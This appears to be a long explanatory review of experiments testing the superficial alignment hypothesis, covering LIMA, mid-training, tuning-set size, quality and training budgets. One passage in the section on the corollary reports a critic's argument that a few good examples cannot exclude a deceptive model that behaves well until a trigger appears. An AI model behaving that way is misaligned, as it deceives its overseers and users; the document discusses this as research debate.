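# Testing the superficial alignment hypothesis by varying the size, quality and source of tuning data

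## Stating the hypothesis so that a data experiment can test it

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers first train it at length on a very large corpus (pretraining), then turn it into an assistant through several shorter stages (together, post-training). According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the hypothesis and supported it by tuning a model on only 1,000 examples.

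The question matters for safety as well as for the price of training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that if a model already has a dangerous ability, people with little data and computing power may be able to bring it out. Adding an ability that the model lacks takes more of both. Researchers call the first *eliciting* an ability and the second *teaching* it.

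An obvious test is to change the tuning data and measure what the model gains. The result tests the hypothesis only if the experimenter has decided which training counts as pretraining, how many examples count as few, and what score is good enough.

### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and intermediate models for every training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages in order. An invented arithmetic problem can show what changes from one stage to the next: a train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45, so how long is the journey?

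- In pretraining the model reads up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the web and from academic PDFs, and learns to predict each next token. The sum might sit on a worksheet between two others, with no answer near it.
- In mid-training the model reads another 100 billion tokens, which the developers selected to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. The sum now comes with a worked solution, but the task is still to predict the next token.
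- In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate responses to prompts. The sum is the prompt, and "2 hours 35 minutes", with the working, is the response.
- In preference tuning the model gets two responses to the same prompt with a mark on the better one, say a clear explanation against a muddled one.
- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the model writes its own answers. A program compares each with the known result and rewards the matches.

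After mid-training, Olmo 3 also has a training step with long documents. Its developers count this step as part of making the base model, which is the model before any post-training. An instruct model is one that its developer has post-trained to follow instructions. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took roughly 56 days, with about 47 spent on the base model and about 9 on everything after it.

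Mid-training blurs the division between pretraining and post-training. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition and use it for a phase between the two that mixes specialised text, often including instructions with responses, into general text. The phase uses the same next-token prediction objective as pretraining (*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, 2025), but its data is often of the kind used in post-training. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in Olmo 3's mid-training to prepare the model for later stages. The *Laguna* models had about 60 billion tokens of mid-training, with 30% of the budget going to general chat and another 40% to logic and reasoning (*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, 2026). In *EngGPT2* (2026), the mid-training set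 consists of public post-training and reasoning datasets, so examples that one laboratory would use for fine-tuning are part of another's base model.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17.0 billion tokens of FLAN, a large collection of task instructions with responses, in the mid-training pool of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The 1,000 examples of Zhou and colleagues come to about 750,000 tokens. Repeating their experiment on OLMo 2 would add those tokens to a model that may already have been trained on billions of tokens of instruction data.

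If everything before fine-tuning counts as pretraining, a developer can make the hypothesis truer by moving instruction data one stage earlier. Researchers can guard against this by starting from a checkpoint saved before mid-training, as Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) did in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* for most of their measurements on Olmo 3 and a smaller model, SmolLM3. They can also avoid base models with undisclosed data. Ettinger and colleagues complain that the leading open work on reinforcement learning builds on such models, whose mid-training data may include test questions that outsiders cannot check for.

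The effect of mid-training seems to depend on the subject. Liu and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, mixed in specialised data partway, and then fine-tuned every model on the same small datasets. In the largest model, adding code lowered the prediction loss on Python after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888, and adding mathematics lowered the loss on school mathematics from 0.942 to 0.851. Adding instruction data from FLAN made almost no difference, even when the fine-tuning set was the one from *LIMA*. But the models were small and the study measured prediction rather than how well they follow instructions, so this null result does little to settle the concern about OLMo 2. The results for code and mathematics are harder to dismiss, because the same tuning set gave different outcomes depending on the model's earlier training data.

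### The wording, the corollary and three claims

Zhou and colleagues wrote that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means adapting a base model to be useful, not the wider problem of giving AI systems acceptable goals.

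A base model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. After the question about the train, likely continuations include a good answer, three more questions from the same worksheet, and a forum user's complaint about delays. According to the hypothesis, the good answers are already in the model's distribution, and tuning moves the model towards the part that contains them, which is the "subdistribution of formats".

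From this Zhou and colleagues drew the corollary that, if alignment is largely a matter of style, one could "sufficiently tune" a base model with "a rather small set of examples". A data experiment tests this corollary, which is imprecise. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a forum post, objects that nobody has defined "sufficiently", and argues that if the corollary is false, so is the hypothesis. It also argues against the corollary on theoretical grounds. A base model has learned from harmful and dishonest writers as well as from honest ones. A small set of good examples fits an honest writer, but it fits equally well a deceptive one who behaves well until some trigger appears, so the examples cannot rule out the deceptive writer. One reply in the discussion is that *ensuring* good responses was never part of the hypothesis. Both sides have a point because they apply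 different standards. Zhou and colleagues might consider a model sufficiently tuned if it responds safely to 80% of risky prompts, while their critic might not.

Concluding that the hypothesis is false because its corollary is false also requires a premise that the post leaves out, that models can learn a format from few examples. If some style took 50,000 examples to learn, the corollary would be false even if post-training taught only style. The premise looks safe for ordinary formats. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that formatting errors in mathematics and multi-step questions levelled off after about 100 examples.

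Raghavendra and colleagues also split the hypothesis into three claims, which do not stand or fall together:

- a model's knowledge comes entirely from pretraining;
- post-training is largely about style and teaches no new capabilities;
- a small number of examples can saturate performance on a given task, which means that more examples bring no measurable gain.

Each claim needs its own experiment. Testing the claim about knowledge requires facts that the base model cannot have read, testing the claim about style requires a score that does not reward style, and testing the claim about saturation requires a series of tuning sets of increasing size. The claims are stricter than the original hypothesis in two places. Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", so a single fact learned in fine-tuning would refute the claim about knowledge but not their sentence. They also wrote "sufficiently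 tune", which is not obviously the same as reaching the ceiling.

The claim about style is also hard to test because some changes in a model are neither changes in style nor new abilities. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six base models and their post-trained versions on tasks that included judging whether statements with and without negation are true. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, classified the statements as true or false with accuracy at or near the ceiling in every model. Several base models nevertheless made no use of this information in their answers, and post-training corrected this. A benchmark would record a large gain in ability, although the information was already in the base model and the gain had nothing to do with the format of the answer. Laubrock considers the results largely consistent with the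 hypothesis as far as the representation of the text is concerned, but someone who scored only the answers might well have concluded the opposite.

### From the amount of data to the stage

Data experiments on the hypothesis use the amount of tuning data a model needs to infer where an ability came from. Needing little data is taken as evidence that the ability came from pretraining, and needing a lot as evidence that it came from tuning, but neither inference is secure.

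If a few hundred examples are enough, whatever else the task requires must have been in the model already or have been easy to learn from those examples. The score does not show which, because two base models can both get journey-time sums right after tuning even if only one could work them out before. That model may have calculated the times correctly but failed to stop after the answer. The other may have handled hours and minutes separately without carrying sixty minutes over into an hour, and may have learned that rule from fifty sums because it is simple.

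A small tuning set can also carry more information than its size suggests. In one toy model from Donoway and colleagues, a learner starts with several equally likely rules, and a single example fits only one of them. If there are 1,024 rules, that example removes ten bits of uncertainty, even if its label is just yes or no. They use the model to explain why minimal fine-tuning can transform performance. They suggest that a pretrained network may have narrowed the options so far that one example picks out the right one. If someone asks for 2 + 2, "4" is a correct reply, but so are "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2", and one example shows which is wanted. A small set can also lead a model to wrong judgments. To teach models to tell human writing from AI writing, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a tuning set. The models got better at judging newspaper and textbook passages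 but labelled human and AI chat messages the wrong way round.

As a control, Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to adapt a randomly initialised copy of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to school mathematics. They never got it above 1.1%, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%. Pretraining was therefore necessary, but this control cannot show whether it supplied the ability itself or only made the ability much easier to acquire.

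A better check is to look for the ability before any tuning, by sampling the base model many times on each problem. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain why a low score on the first attempt proves so little. Write p₀(y) for the probability that the base model gives response y to a prompt, and R(y) for the reward that y earns. If training maximises reward while a penalty of strength β holds the model near its starting point, the best attainable distribution is proportional to

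p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. If the right answer starts at 1 in 1,000 and a popular wrong answer at 1 in 2, the right answer becomes more likely than the wrong one once the difference in their rewards, divided by β, exceeds ln 500, or about 6.2. A model can thus go from nearly always wrong to nearly always right on a benchmark even though training has only reweighted responses it could already produce. Li and Liu show that supervised fine-tuning fits the same form, with demonstrations replacing the reward.

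The account of tuning as reweighting cannot explain how a model gains an output that had zero probability, since multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. In practice a language model gives almost any string some tiny probability, so Li and Liu ask what a model can produce within a finite budget of attempts. They call it creation when training extends that set. Whether training counts as creation therefore depends on the budget. A solution that turns up once in 100,000 attempts is within reach of a laboratory with a large cluster, but of almost no one else. They add that the type of training method does not determine whether creation has occurred. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model can teach behavior that the base model would hardly ever have produced, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model may only amplify what that model already produces.

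In a middle case, a model has the parts of an ability but not the whole. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring both before post-training begins, by checking how often complete solutions appear in a large number of samples and how reliably the model carries out each component skill when the skills are combined for it. In synthetic tasks on three small models, Qu found that some models with every component skill gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A modest amount of supervised practice at combining the skills made complete solutions possible, and reinforcement learning then brought substantial gains. It would be odd to call the resulting ability wholly old or wholly new. Qu acknowledges that when answers are short or come from a small set, enough samples will include the right one by luck. Someone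 therefore has to read a share of the successful solutions.

A score that keeps rising as the tuning set grows is consistent with two explanations: the model may be learning something new, or it may be learning to apply its existing reasoning effectively. Raghavendra and colleagues take their rising curves in mathematics and reasoning as evidence that pretraining does not supply all of a model's capabilities, but they allow for the second explanation in the same passage.

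A model's score can rise slowly as tuning examples are added, even when tuning only elicits what the model can already do. Suppose that a task has 50 equally common types of problem, and that the model can already solve all of them but needs one example of each type as a cue for how to respond. On average, 50 randomly drawn examples cover about 64% of the types, 100 cover about 87%, and it takes about 225 to cover them all. The score keeps rising until then, though the model learns no mathematics. Donoway and colleagues use the same arithmetic (the coupon collector's problem) for a task that a model must learn concept by concept, and the curve of covered concepts would look the same. They conclude more generally that neither accuracy nor the number of examples needed cleanly separates eliciting from teaching. They propose measuring the information that a model absorbs from its tuning data,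 and *Bits That Count* reports experiments in which elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching did.

### Reaching the ceiling or reaching a good score

Much of the disagreement about the hypothesis comes from two readings of the corollary. On the saturation reading, a few examples are enough for the model to reach its best score, so more data brings no measurable gain. On the threshold reading, a few examples are enough for it to reach a good score, and whether it improves further doesn't matter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues adopt a version of the threshold reading in which they measure the amount of adaptation by the length of a computer program, and they attribute the saturation reading to critics of the hypothesis, including Raghavendra and colleagues.

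A hypothetical learning curve shows how much the readings of the hypothesis differ. A base model is tuned on increasingly large sets of mathematics problems, and it does not improve beyond the last column.

| Tuning examples | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 12% | 48% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

Suppose the experimenter had set 70% as a good score and 1,000 examples as a small set. The hypothesis then passes under the threshold reading, by one point. It fails under the saturation reading, because even with two points allowed for noise, the model would need 84% at 1,000 examples. It is 13 points short of that, and still short at 10,000. A supporter can correctly point out that the first 1,000 examples brought 59 of the 74 points that tuning could add, and a critic can correctly answer, from the same five scores, that further tuning data then halved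 the error rate, from 29% to 14%.

Both readings have problems. The result under the threshold reading depends on the threshold chosen. The invented model fails at 85%, and an experimenter who picks the number after seeing the curve can choose the result. Vergara-Browne and colleagues concede that there is no principled way to choose a single target, and they instead report the whole trade-off between the score and the amount of adaptation. The saturation reading needs no target, but a model that climbed to 20% after 100 examples and stayed there would satisfy it while being useless at the task. Testing it also requires data well beyond the supposed plateau, and some curves cannot satisfy it. Raghavendra and colleagues fitted their results with a power law, in which accuracy grows as a fixed power of the number of examples, and such a curve has no plateau short of a perfect score.

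The word "sufficiently" in the corollary favors the threshold reading, since it suggests a standard below the maximum. The saturation claim is easier to refute, which is perhaps why critics have preferred it. But refuting it is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it appears, because performance would also keep rising with more data if tuning were slowly eliciting abilities the model learned in pretraining.

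An experimenter can vary six things in a study of this kind. Taken literally, each reading implies the predictions below for a task that the hypothesis is supposed to cover.

| What varies | Saturation reading | Threshold reading |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | The score stops rising after a small set | A small set reaches the target; later gains are allowed |
| Tasks | Mathematics and code level off as early as chat does | Many hard tasks reach their targets with few examples, though some may go on improving for long |
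| Diversity of prompts | Once the set covers the needed formats, more variety adds nothing | Variety may reduce the number of examples needed for the target |
| Quality of responses | Better responses bring the plateau forward; a larger supply of them does not raise it | A small clean set reaches the target; a careless one may need to be larger |
| Source of responses | People and stronger models yield the same ceiling once style is equal | Any source that shows the right format can reach the target |
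| Base model | A better base model has a higher ceiling, and each model reaches its own with few examples | A better base model needs fewer examples; a weak one may never reach the target |

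## Tuning a base model on a thousand curated examples

Zhou and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, based their case for the hypothesis mainly on one model, which they named LIMA, for "less is more for alignment". They made it by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with good responses, without preference tuning or reinforcement learning. They then had people compare LIMA's answers with those of the leading assistants of the time.

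### Choosing the examples

Zhou and colleagues wanted prompts on as many subjects as possible and responses in a single style, that of a helpful assistant. Three quarters of the examples came from websites.

| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | Top answers to top questions, filtered by rules |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 | The same |
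| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | Random articles from random categories |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 | Picked by hand |
| The paper's authors | 200 | 334 | Written by hand |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 | One example from each of 50 tasks, lightly edited |

Going by the averages, wikiHow supplied a fifth of the examples but nearly half of the set's 750,000 tokens.

Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer sites, the most popular of which is about programming. Zhou and colleagues sampled the sites with a "temperature" of 3 to keep the big ones from crowding out the rest. In the usual form of this method, a site with 1,000 times as many questions as another is sampled only 10 times as often (10 is the cube root of 1,000). Within each site, they took the highest-rated questions and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. They dropped answers shorter than 1,200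 characters or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. They removed links and images but kept lists and blocks of code. Most of these rules concern style, and only the votes carry any information about whether an answer is right.

For wikiHow examples, the authors used the title as the prompt and the article as the response, changing "This article" at the start to "The following answer". On Reddit, jokes often got more votes than serious replies, so the authors selected stories and poems from the site by hand. In the 200 responses they wrote themselves, they usually acknowledged the question before answering it, because early trials suggested that this helped the model. Thirteen of their prompts were harmful requests, which they fully or partially refused in the responses.

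A lot of human judgment went into the 1,000 examples, which the count does not reflect. Zhou and colleagues call this effort the main limitation of their approach and say it would be hard to scale up.

### Training and picking a checkpoint

Zhou and colleagues trained the model for 15 epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 32 examples, for a total of about 470 weight updates. They added a special token to mark the end of each turn so the model would learn when to stop. To limit overfitting, they used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and applied more of it in the higher layers.

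As training went on, the model's perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples got worse, while the quality of its answers, as graded by ChatGPT, improved. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better), and researchers often use it to decide which version of a model to keep. Because it would have favored versions with worse answers here, Zhou and colleagues chose a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 development prompts they had written themselves.

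Picking one of a few checkpoints gives a model very little information, so it barely weakens the claim that 1,000 examples were enough. But anyone repeating the experiment who stops training when perplexity is lowest could get a much worse assistant from the same data.

### Comparing LIMA with the assistants of 2023

The test set had 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit's r/AskReddit and 230 from the authors. For each prompt, crowd workers saw a response from LIMA and one from another model, in random order and without the models' names. They could answer that one response was "significantly better" or that neither was.

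Zhou and colleagues compared LIMA with five other models: Alpaca 65B, DaVinci003 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Bard from Google, and Claude from Anthropic. They made Alpaca 65B by tuning the same LLaMA base model they used for LIMA on 52,000 machine-written examples. They collected the other models' responses in April 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model available, so the results don't show how LIMA would compare with current assistants.

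Annotators preferred LIMA's response or called a tie in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Bard and 65% with DaVinci003. The table splits these figures into wins and ties. Its last column comes from *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. The post estimates which way the ties leaned by assuming that annotators' preferences follow a bell curve and that annotators call a tie when their preference is weak.

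| Rival | LIMA better | Neither | LIMA worse | LIMA's share without ties (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

If each prompt counts as one independent vote, LIMA's nine-point lead over DaVinci003 has a margin of error of about ten points, so the claim that it beat a model trained with human feedback is less certain than it looks. Its 27-point lead over Alpaca is well outside the margin.

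The results were similar when GPT-4 was the judge instead, and it preferred LIMA's response to its own 19% of the time. On a shared set of 50 comparisons, crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time and with GPT-4 78% of the time, counting half a point when only one of the two called a tie. The figure for crowd workers is probably inflated, since Zhou and colleagues had picked the annotators who agreed most in a screening round.

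Zhou and colleagues say that LIMA's ability to compete with the best models "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but only the comparison with Alpaca keeps the base model fixed. GPT-4 and Claude had different pretraining, so LIMA may have lost to them because its base model was weaker, which would fit the hypothesis. Its results against DaVinci003 and Bard are ambiguous for the same reason. In the Alpaca comparison, which is better evidence, 1,000 curated examples beat 52,000 machine-written ones on open-ended prompts. But the two tuning sets differ in size, in who wrote the responses and in how varied the prompts are, so the result can't show which difference mattered.

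The authors also graded 50 of LIMA's responses without comparing them to another model's. They rated 25 excellent and 19 acceptable, and failed 6. Of the 50 prompts, 43 had a training example with a somewhat similar format, so the authors added 13 unfamiliar prompts to the other 7. Of these 20 responses, 9 were excellent, 7 were acceptable and 4 failed. That is close to the overall result, though with 20 responses, changing one grade changes a percentage by five points. In one unfamiliar prompt, the user asked for a pizza from Domino's. LIMA offered a link to the website, with a placeholder instead of the address, and then explained that it could not place the order without the user's credit card.

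### Criticism of the comparison

The LessWrong post calls the paper "straightforwardly misleading". It objects partly to the phrase "equivalent or strictly preferred", because a figure of 43% sounds like near parity, yet annotators preferred GPT-4 outright about three times as often as LIMA. "Equivalent" meant only that neither response was significantly better. This is a fair criticism of the abstract, although the paper also has a chart with the full split. One commenter replied that GPT-4 was the best model available, so it was a much harder comparison than models with similar training budgets.

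The choice of test prompts is a more serious problem. One group of authors wrote the training and development prompts, and another wrote the test prompts. In a footnote, they admit to "significant contact between the groups", which left shared assumptions visible in the data. The test may therefore favor the kinds of request that LIMA was trained on. Separate results for the 70 Reddit prompts would give some idea of how much this helped LIMA.

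The LessWrong post makes a related point about safety, citing Schneier's law that anyone can design a system they can't break themselves. Zhou and colleagues tried 30 sensitive prompts on LIMA but not on its rivals, so we can't tell whether the prompts were hard. The critic adds that developers use human feedback mainly to make harmful or false answers rare, which a preference test on ordinary prompts measures poorly. Zhou and colleagues partly concede this, writing that LIMA is less robust than commercial products and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak response. The post ends by arguing that the superficial alignment hypothesis is probably false, using the argument about deceptive writers from the previous section.

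The critic was most surprised that the paper reported no results on standard benchmarks, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) or TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods). Commenters defended the omission by arguing that human judgment is better than most benchmarks, which may be badly made or may have leaked into training data. They also argued that MMLU measures capabilities that this kind of tuning is unlikely to improve, and the critic agreed that MMLU is not a test of alignment.

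MMLU is worth running because it can test the superficial alignment hypothesis. If tuning teaches only style, a model tuned on 1,000 examples should do about as well on a knowledge test as the same base model tuned on 50,000. *LIMIT* (Jha, Havens et al., 2023) made this comparison by tuning two open base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA's examples and on two instruction sets of 56,200 and 59,300 examples, many of them short factual questions. GPT-4 judged the responses to LIMA's 300 test prompts and preferred the models tuned on LIMA's examples. However, those models did worse than the ones tuned on the large sets on a suite of 34 benchmarks that included MMLU.

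The critic was right that the missing benchmarks would give less flattering results, but those results still fit the hypothesis fairly well. Jha and colleagues also found that models tuned on random subsets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples from the large sets matched models tuned on the full sets on the benchmarks, though they did poorly with GPT-4 as judge. Models tuned on 1,000 of LIMA's examples plus 1,000 from a large set did well on both tests. The extra 1,000 examples probably couldn't have taught enough facts to close a gap across 34 benchmarks. More likely, the models tuned only on LIMA's long answers had already learned the facts but handled short questions badly.

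### Changing the variety, quality and number of examples

To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one factor at a time. They used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and tuning sets of at least 2,000 examples, because training was less stable with 1,000. Each model answered every test prompt five times. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) then graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

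To test the effect of prompt variety, Zhou and colleagues compared 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers with 2,000 wikiHow articles. Both sources are well written, but every wikiHow prompt is a "how to" question. The model tuned on Stack Exchange scored significantly higher. They acknowledge that the sources may differ in other ways, and their figures show that wikiHow responses are more than three times as long.

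To test the effect of quality, they tuned one model on filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on unfiltered ones. Filtering raised the score by 0.5 points. This comparison is cleaner because both sets came from the same source, but the grading scale makes the gain hard to interpret. ChatGPT was told to give a 6 only to responses organised with headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so a poorly organised response with equally good content could get at most a 5. The filters also selected partly for form. Some of the gain could therefore come from answers that are tidier but no more accurate, and the experiment can't show how much.

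Tuning on progressively larger samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers did not improve the score, even though the largest sample was 16 times the size of the smallest. This result is the paper's best evidence for the saturation reading of the corollary.

This result does not rule out a benefit from more examples. Every added example came from the same source and had passed the same filters, so the larger sets held more of the same kind of question and answer. Zhou and colleagues similarly conclude that more data may not help unless the prompts also become more varied. The larger samples may also have been slightly worse. If the sampling followed the original procedure and took each site's best-rated questions first, larger samples would have included lower-rated questions. The test consisted of general requests graded for helpfulness, but on mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong,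 Raghavendra and colleagues found that scores kept rising with more examples.

Experiments on other base models give some support for the plateau. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters on samples of 1,000 and 20,000 examples from a range of datasets. The larger samples did not consistently improve accuracy.

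### Adding thirty dialogues

Each of the 1,000 training examples was a single prompt and response. Zhou and colleagues held ten live conversations with LIMA and found it surprisingly coherent, since it could refer back to earlier turns. But in six of the ten, it failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges.

The researchers then added 30 dialogues, writing ten themselves and adapting twenty from Stack Exchange comments. They tuned the base model again from scratch on all 1,030 examples and held ten more conversations that began with the same prompts. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. When they compared whole conversations, they judged the new version significantly better in seven and tied in three.

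An earlier trial had given a similar result with only six examples. Before adding them, the authors noticed that the model often failed to follow instructions about the structure of an answer. Asked for a coffee shop marketing plan with five named sections, it left out most of them. The six examples had various structural requirements, such as a product page with set headings, but none was a marketing plan. After training on them, the model produced a plan with all five sections.

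These additions are in some ways better evidence for the hypothesis than the comparison with GPT-4, because the base model and nearly all the tuning data stayed the same. Thirty dialogues are very few for learning conversation from scratch, and the model could already converse to some extent. The measurement is weak, though, because the authors both conducted and graded the conversations, and because turns within a conversation are not independent, so the effective sample is closer to ten than to forty. The evidence from the six examples is weaker still, since it comes from a few test questions, and the paper prints two of them.

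### Repeating the experiment on newer base models

Several groups have since tuned newer base models, smaller than LIMA's, on the same examples. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) goes further than LIMA by training models on responses alone, without the instructions that prompted them.

A version of OLMo-7B tuned only on responses, without their prompts, won 43.7% of comparisons with a normally tuned version on a standard set of test prompts, compared with 4.7% for the untuned base model. LIMA's responses often restate the question, so they might have revealed the missing prompts. But removing most of this restating from the data left the win rate almost unchanged, at 43.3%. The base model must therefore already have much of the ability to match an answer to a request, or gain it easily by learning what answers look like.

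The claim that careful curation matters has held up less well. Harada and colleagues tuned ten base models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets. Tuning on LIMA's examples brought no substantial gain over tuning on 1,000 random examples from Alpaca, even though LIMA had outperformed a model tuned on all 52,000 Alpaca examples in the original study. However, only two of the twelve benchmarks grade open-ended answers, which LIMA's examples were meant to improve.

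Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) got a worse result for LIMA in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*. They tuned five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters separately on LIMA, a cleaned version of Alpaca, and 150,000 examples from the Tülu 2 mixture. With the usual training method, LIMA gave every model its lowest average over five benchmarks. Llama 3 8B averaged 45.5 with LIMA, 52.5 with Alpaca and 54.1 with Tülu 2. Three of the five benchmarks test instruction following or conversation, so a lack of trivia practice is unlikely to fully explain LIMA's lower scores.

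The training method accounts for some of the gap. When Chatterjee and colleagues changed how much weight the prompt and the response had in training, the average for Llama 3 8B tuned on LIMA rose to 50.5, although they picked the best of 35 settings using the same benchmarks. The LIMA models also had far less training, with about 80 updates from five passes in batches of 64, compared with more than 2,300 from one pass through the Tülu 2 sample. Zhou and colleagues had chosen their checkpoint after roughly 150 to 310 updates, so the newer models may have done badly partly because they trained too little on the 1,000 examples.

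## Fixing the training budget, the subsets and the sample size

A model tuned on 10,000 examples has usually had more weight updates, or steps, and processed more tokens than one tuned on 100. It may also have passed over each example a different number of times and need a different learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. A plot of scores against the number of examples combines the effects of all these differences, so an experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of the examples has to hold some of the other factors fixed.

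### How steps grow with the data

Raghavendra and colleagues, whose mathematics scores kept rising with more examples, made three passes through every tuning set and used bigger batches for bigger sets. The number of steps is the number of examples times the number of passes, divided by the batch size. Their settings give these figures:

| Examples | Batch size, smaller models | Steps | Batch size, 70B models | Steps |
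|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 150 | 16 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 375 | 32 | 94 |
| 7,500 | 16 | 1,406 | 128 | 176 |

For the smaller models, the data grew 75-fold from the first row to the last, and the number of training steps grew about ninefold. Some of the rise in the scores may come from longer training, and the results can't show how much. Raghavendra and colleagues noticed that batch size had "a big effect" with little data, and their small batches gave the small sets more steps than a uniform batch size would have. But they kept the learning rate the same throughout. If the models with 100 examples were still undertrained, the curve is steeper than it should be and makes the case for saturation look weaker than it is.

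### Equal steps, equal tokens or separate tuning

An experimenter can match the runs in several ways. The table shows each one for two hypothetical training sets, of 100 and 10,000 examples, with a batch size of 20.

| Held equal | 100 examples | 10,000 examples | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 3 passes, 15 steps | 3 passes, 1,500 steps | What does a standard recipe give at each size? |
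| Steps | 300 passes, 1,500 steps | 3 passes, 1,500 steps | Are new examples worth more than repeats of old ones? |
| Tokens, if the 100 examples are twice as long | 150 passes, 750 steps | 3 passes, 1,500 steps | Which set gives more for the same computing cost? |
| Tuning effort | Its own best settings | Its own best settings | How far can each set take the model? |

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared runs with the same number of updates. They tuned three base models on long chains of thought, which are written solutions of hundreds or thousands of words that include checking and backtracking before the answer. Every run in the table below had 51,200 updates, each on one example. The scores are average accuracies on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level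 science questions.

| Passes | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Repeating a small set beat a single pass over a large one in all three models, though Qwen3-4B had lost most of the benefit at 128 passes. The researchers chose each model's learning rate using the single pass over 51,200 examples, which should, if anything, have favored the large set.

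At least part of the advantage of repetition came from models learning to finish their answers. Olmo models trained for one pass finished only 24% of their answers within the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes, and an unfinished solution has no final answer to mark. Learning to finish seems closer to learning a format than to learning mathematics. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that repetition brings out abilities the base model already had.

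In the same study, whether more data helped depended on whether the comparison fixed the number of passes or the number of updates. A second experiment used mathematics solutions written by a Qwen3-8B model. With 16 passes over the data, increasing the set from 400 examples to 1,600 raised Olmo3-7B's average from 26.1% to 35.5%. But when the number of updates was fixed at 25,600, going from 1,600 examples to 25,600 lowered the average from 35.5% to 13.3%. Both comparisons are correct, so someone could argue either side of the saturation question by reporting only one of them.

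Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the same conclusion in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on long mathematics solutions for 640 steps per run. With batches of 32, the model scored 61.7% on AIME 2024 after eight passes over about 2,500 examples, and 48.0% after one pass over about 20,000. A third run made eight passes over the 20,000 examples in batches of 256 and reached 66.0%. It scored slightly higher than the 2,500-example run on all five reasoning tests, so variety probably still helped, but the model also trained on about eight times as many tokens in the same number of steps.

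Of the four designs, separate tuning comes closest to testing the corollary, because the corollary concerns what a small set can do for a model when someone uses it well. It also needs the most compute. Five sizes, three learning rates and three lengths of training make 45 runs before any repeats.

### Learning rate and length of training

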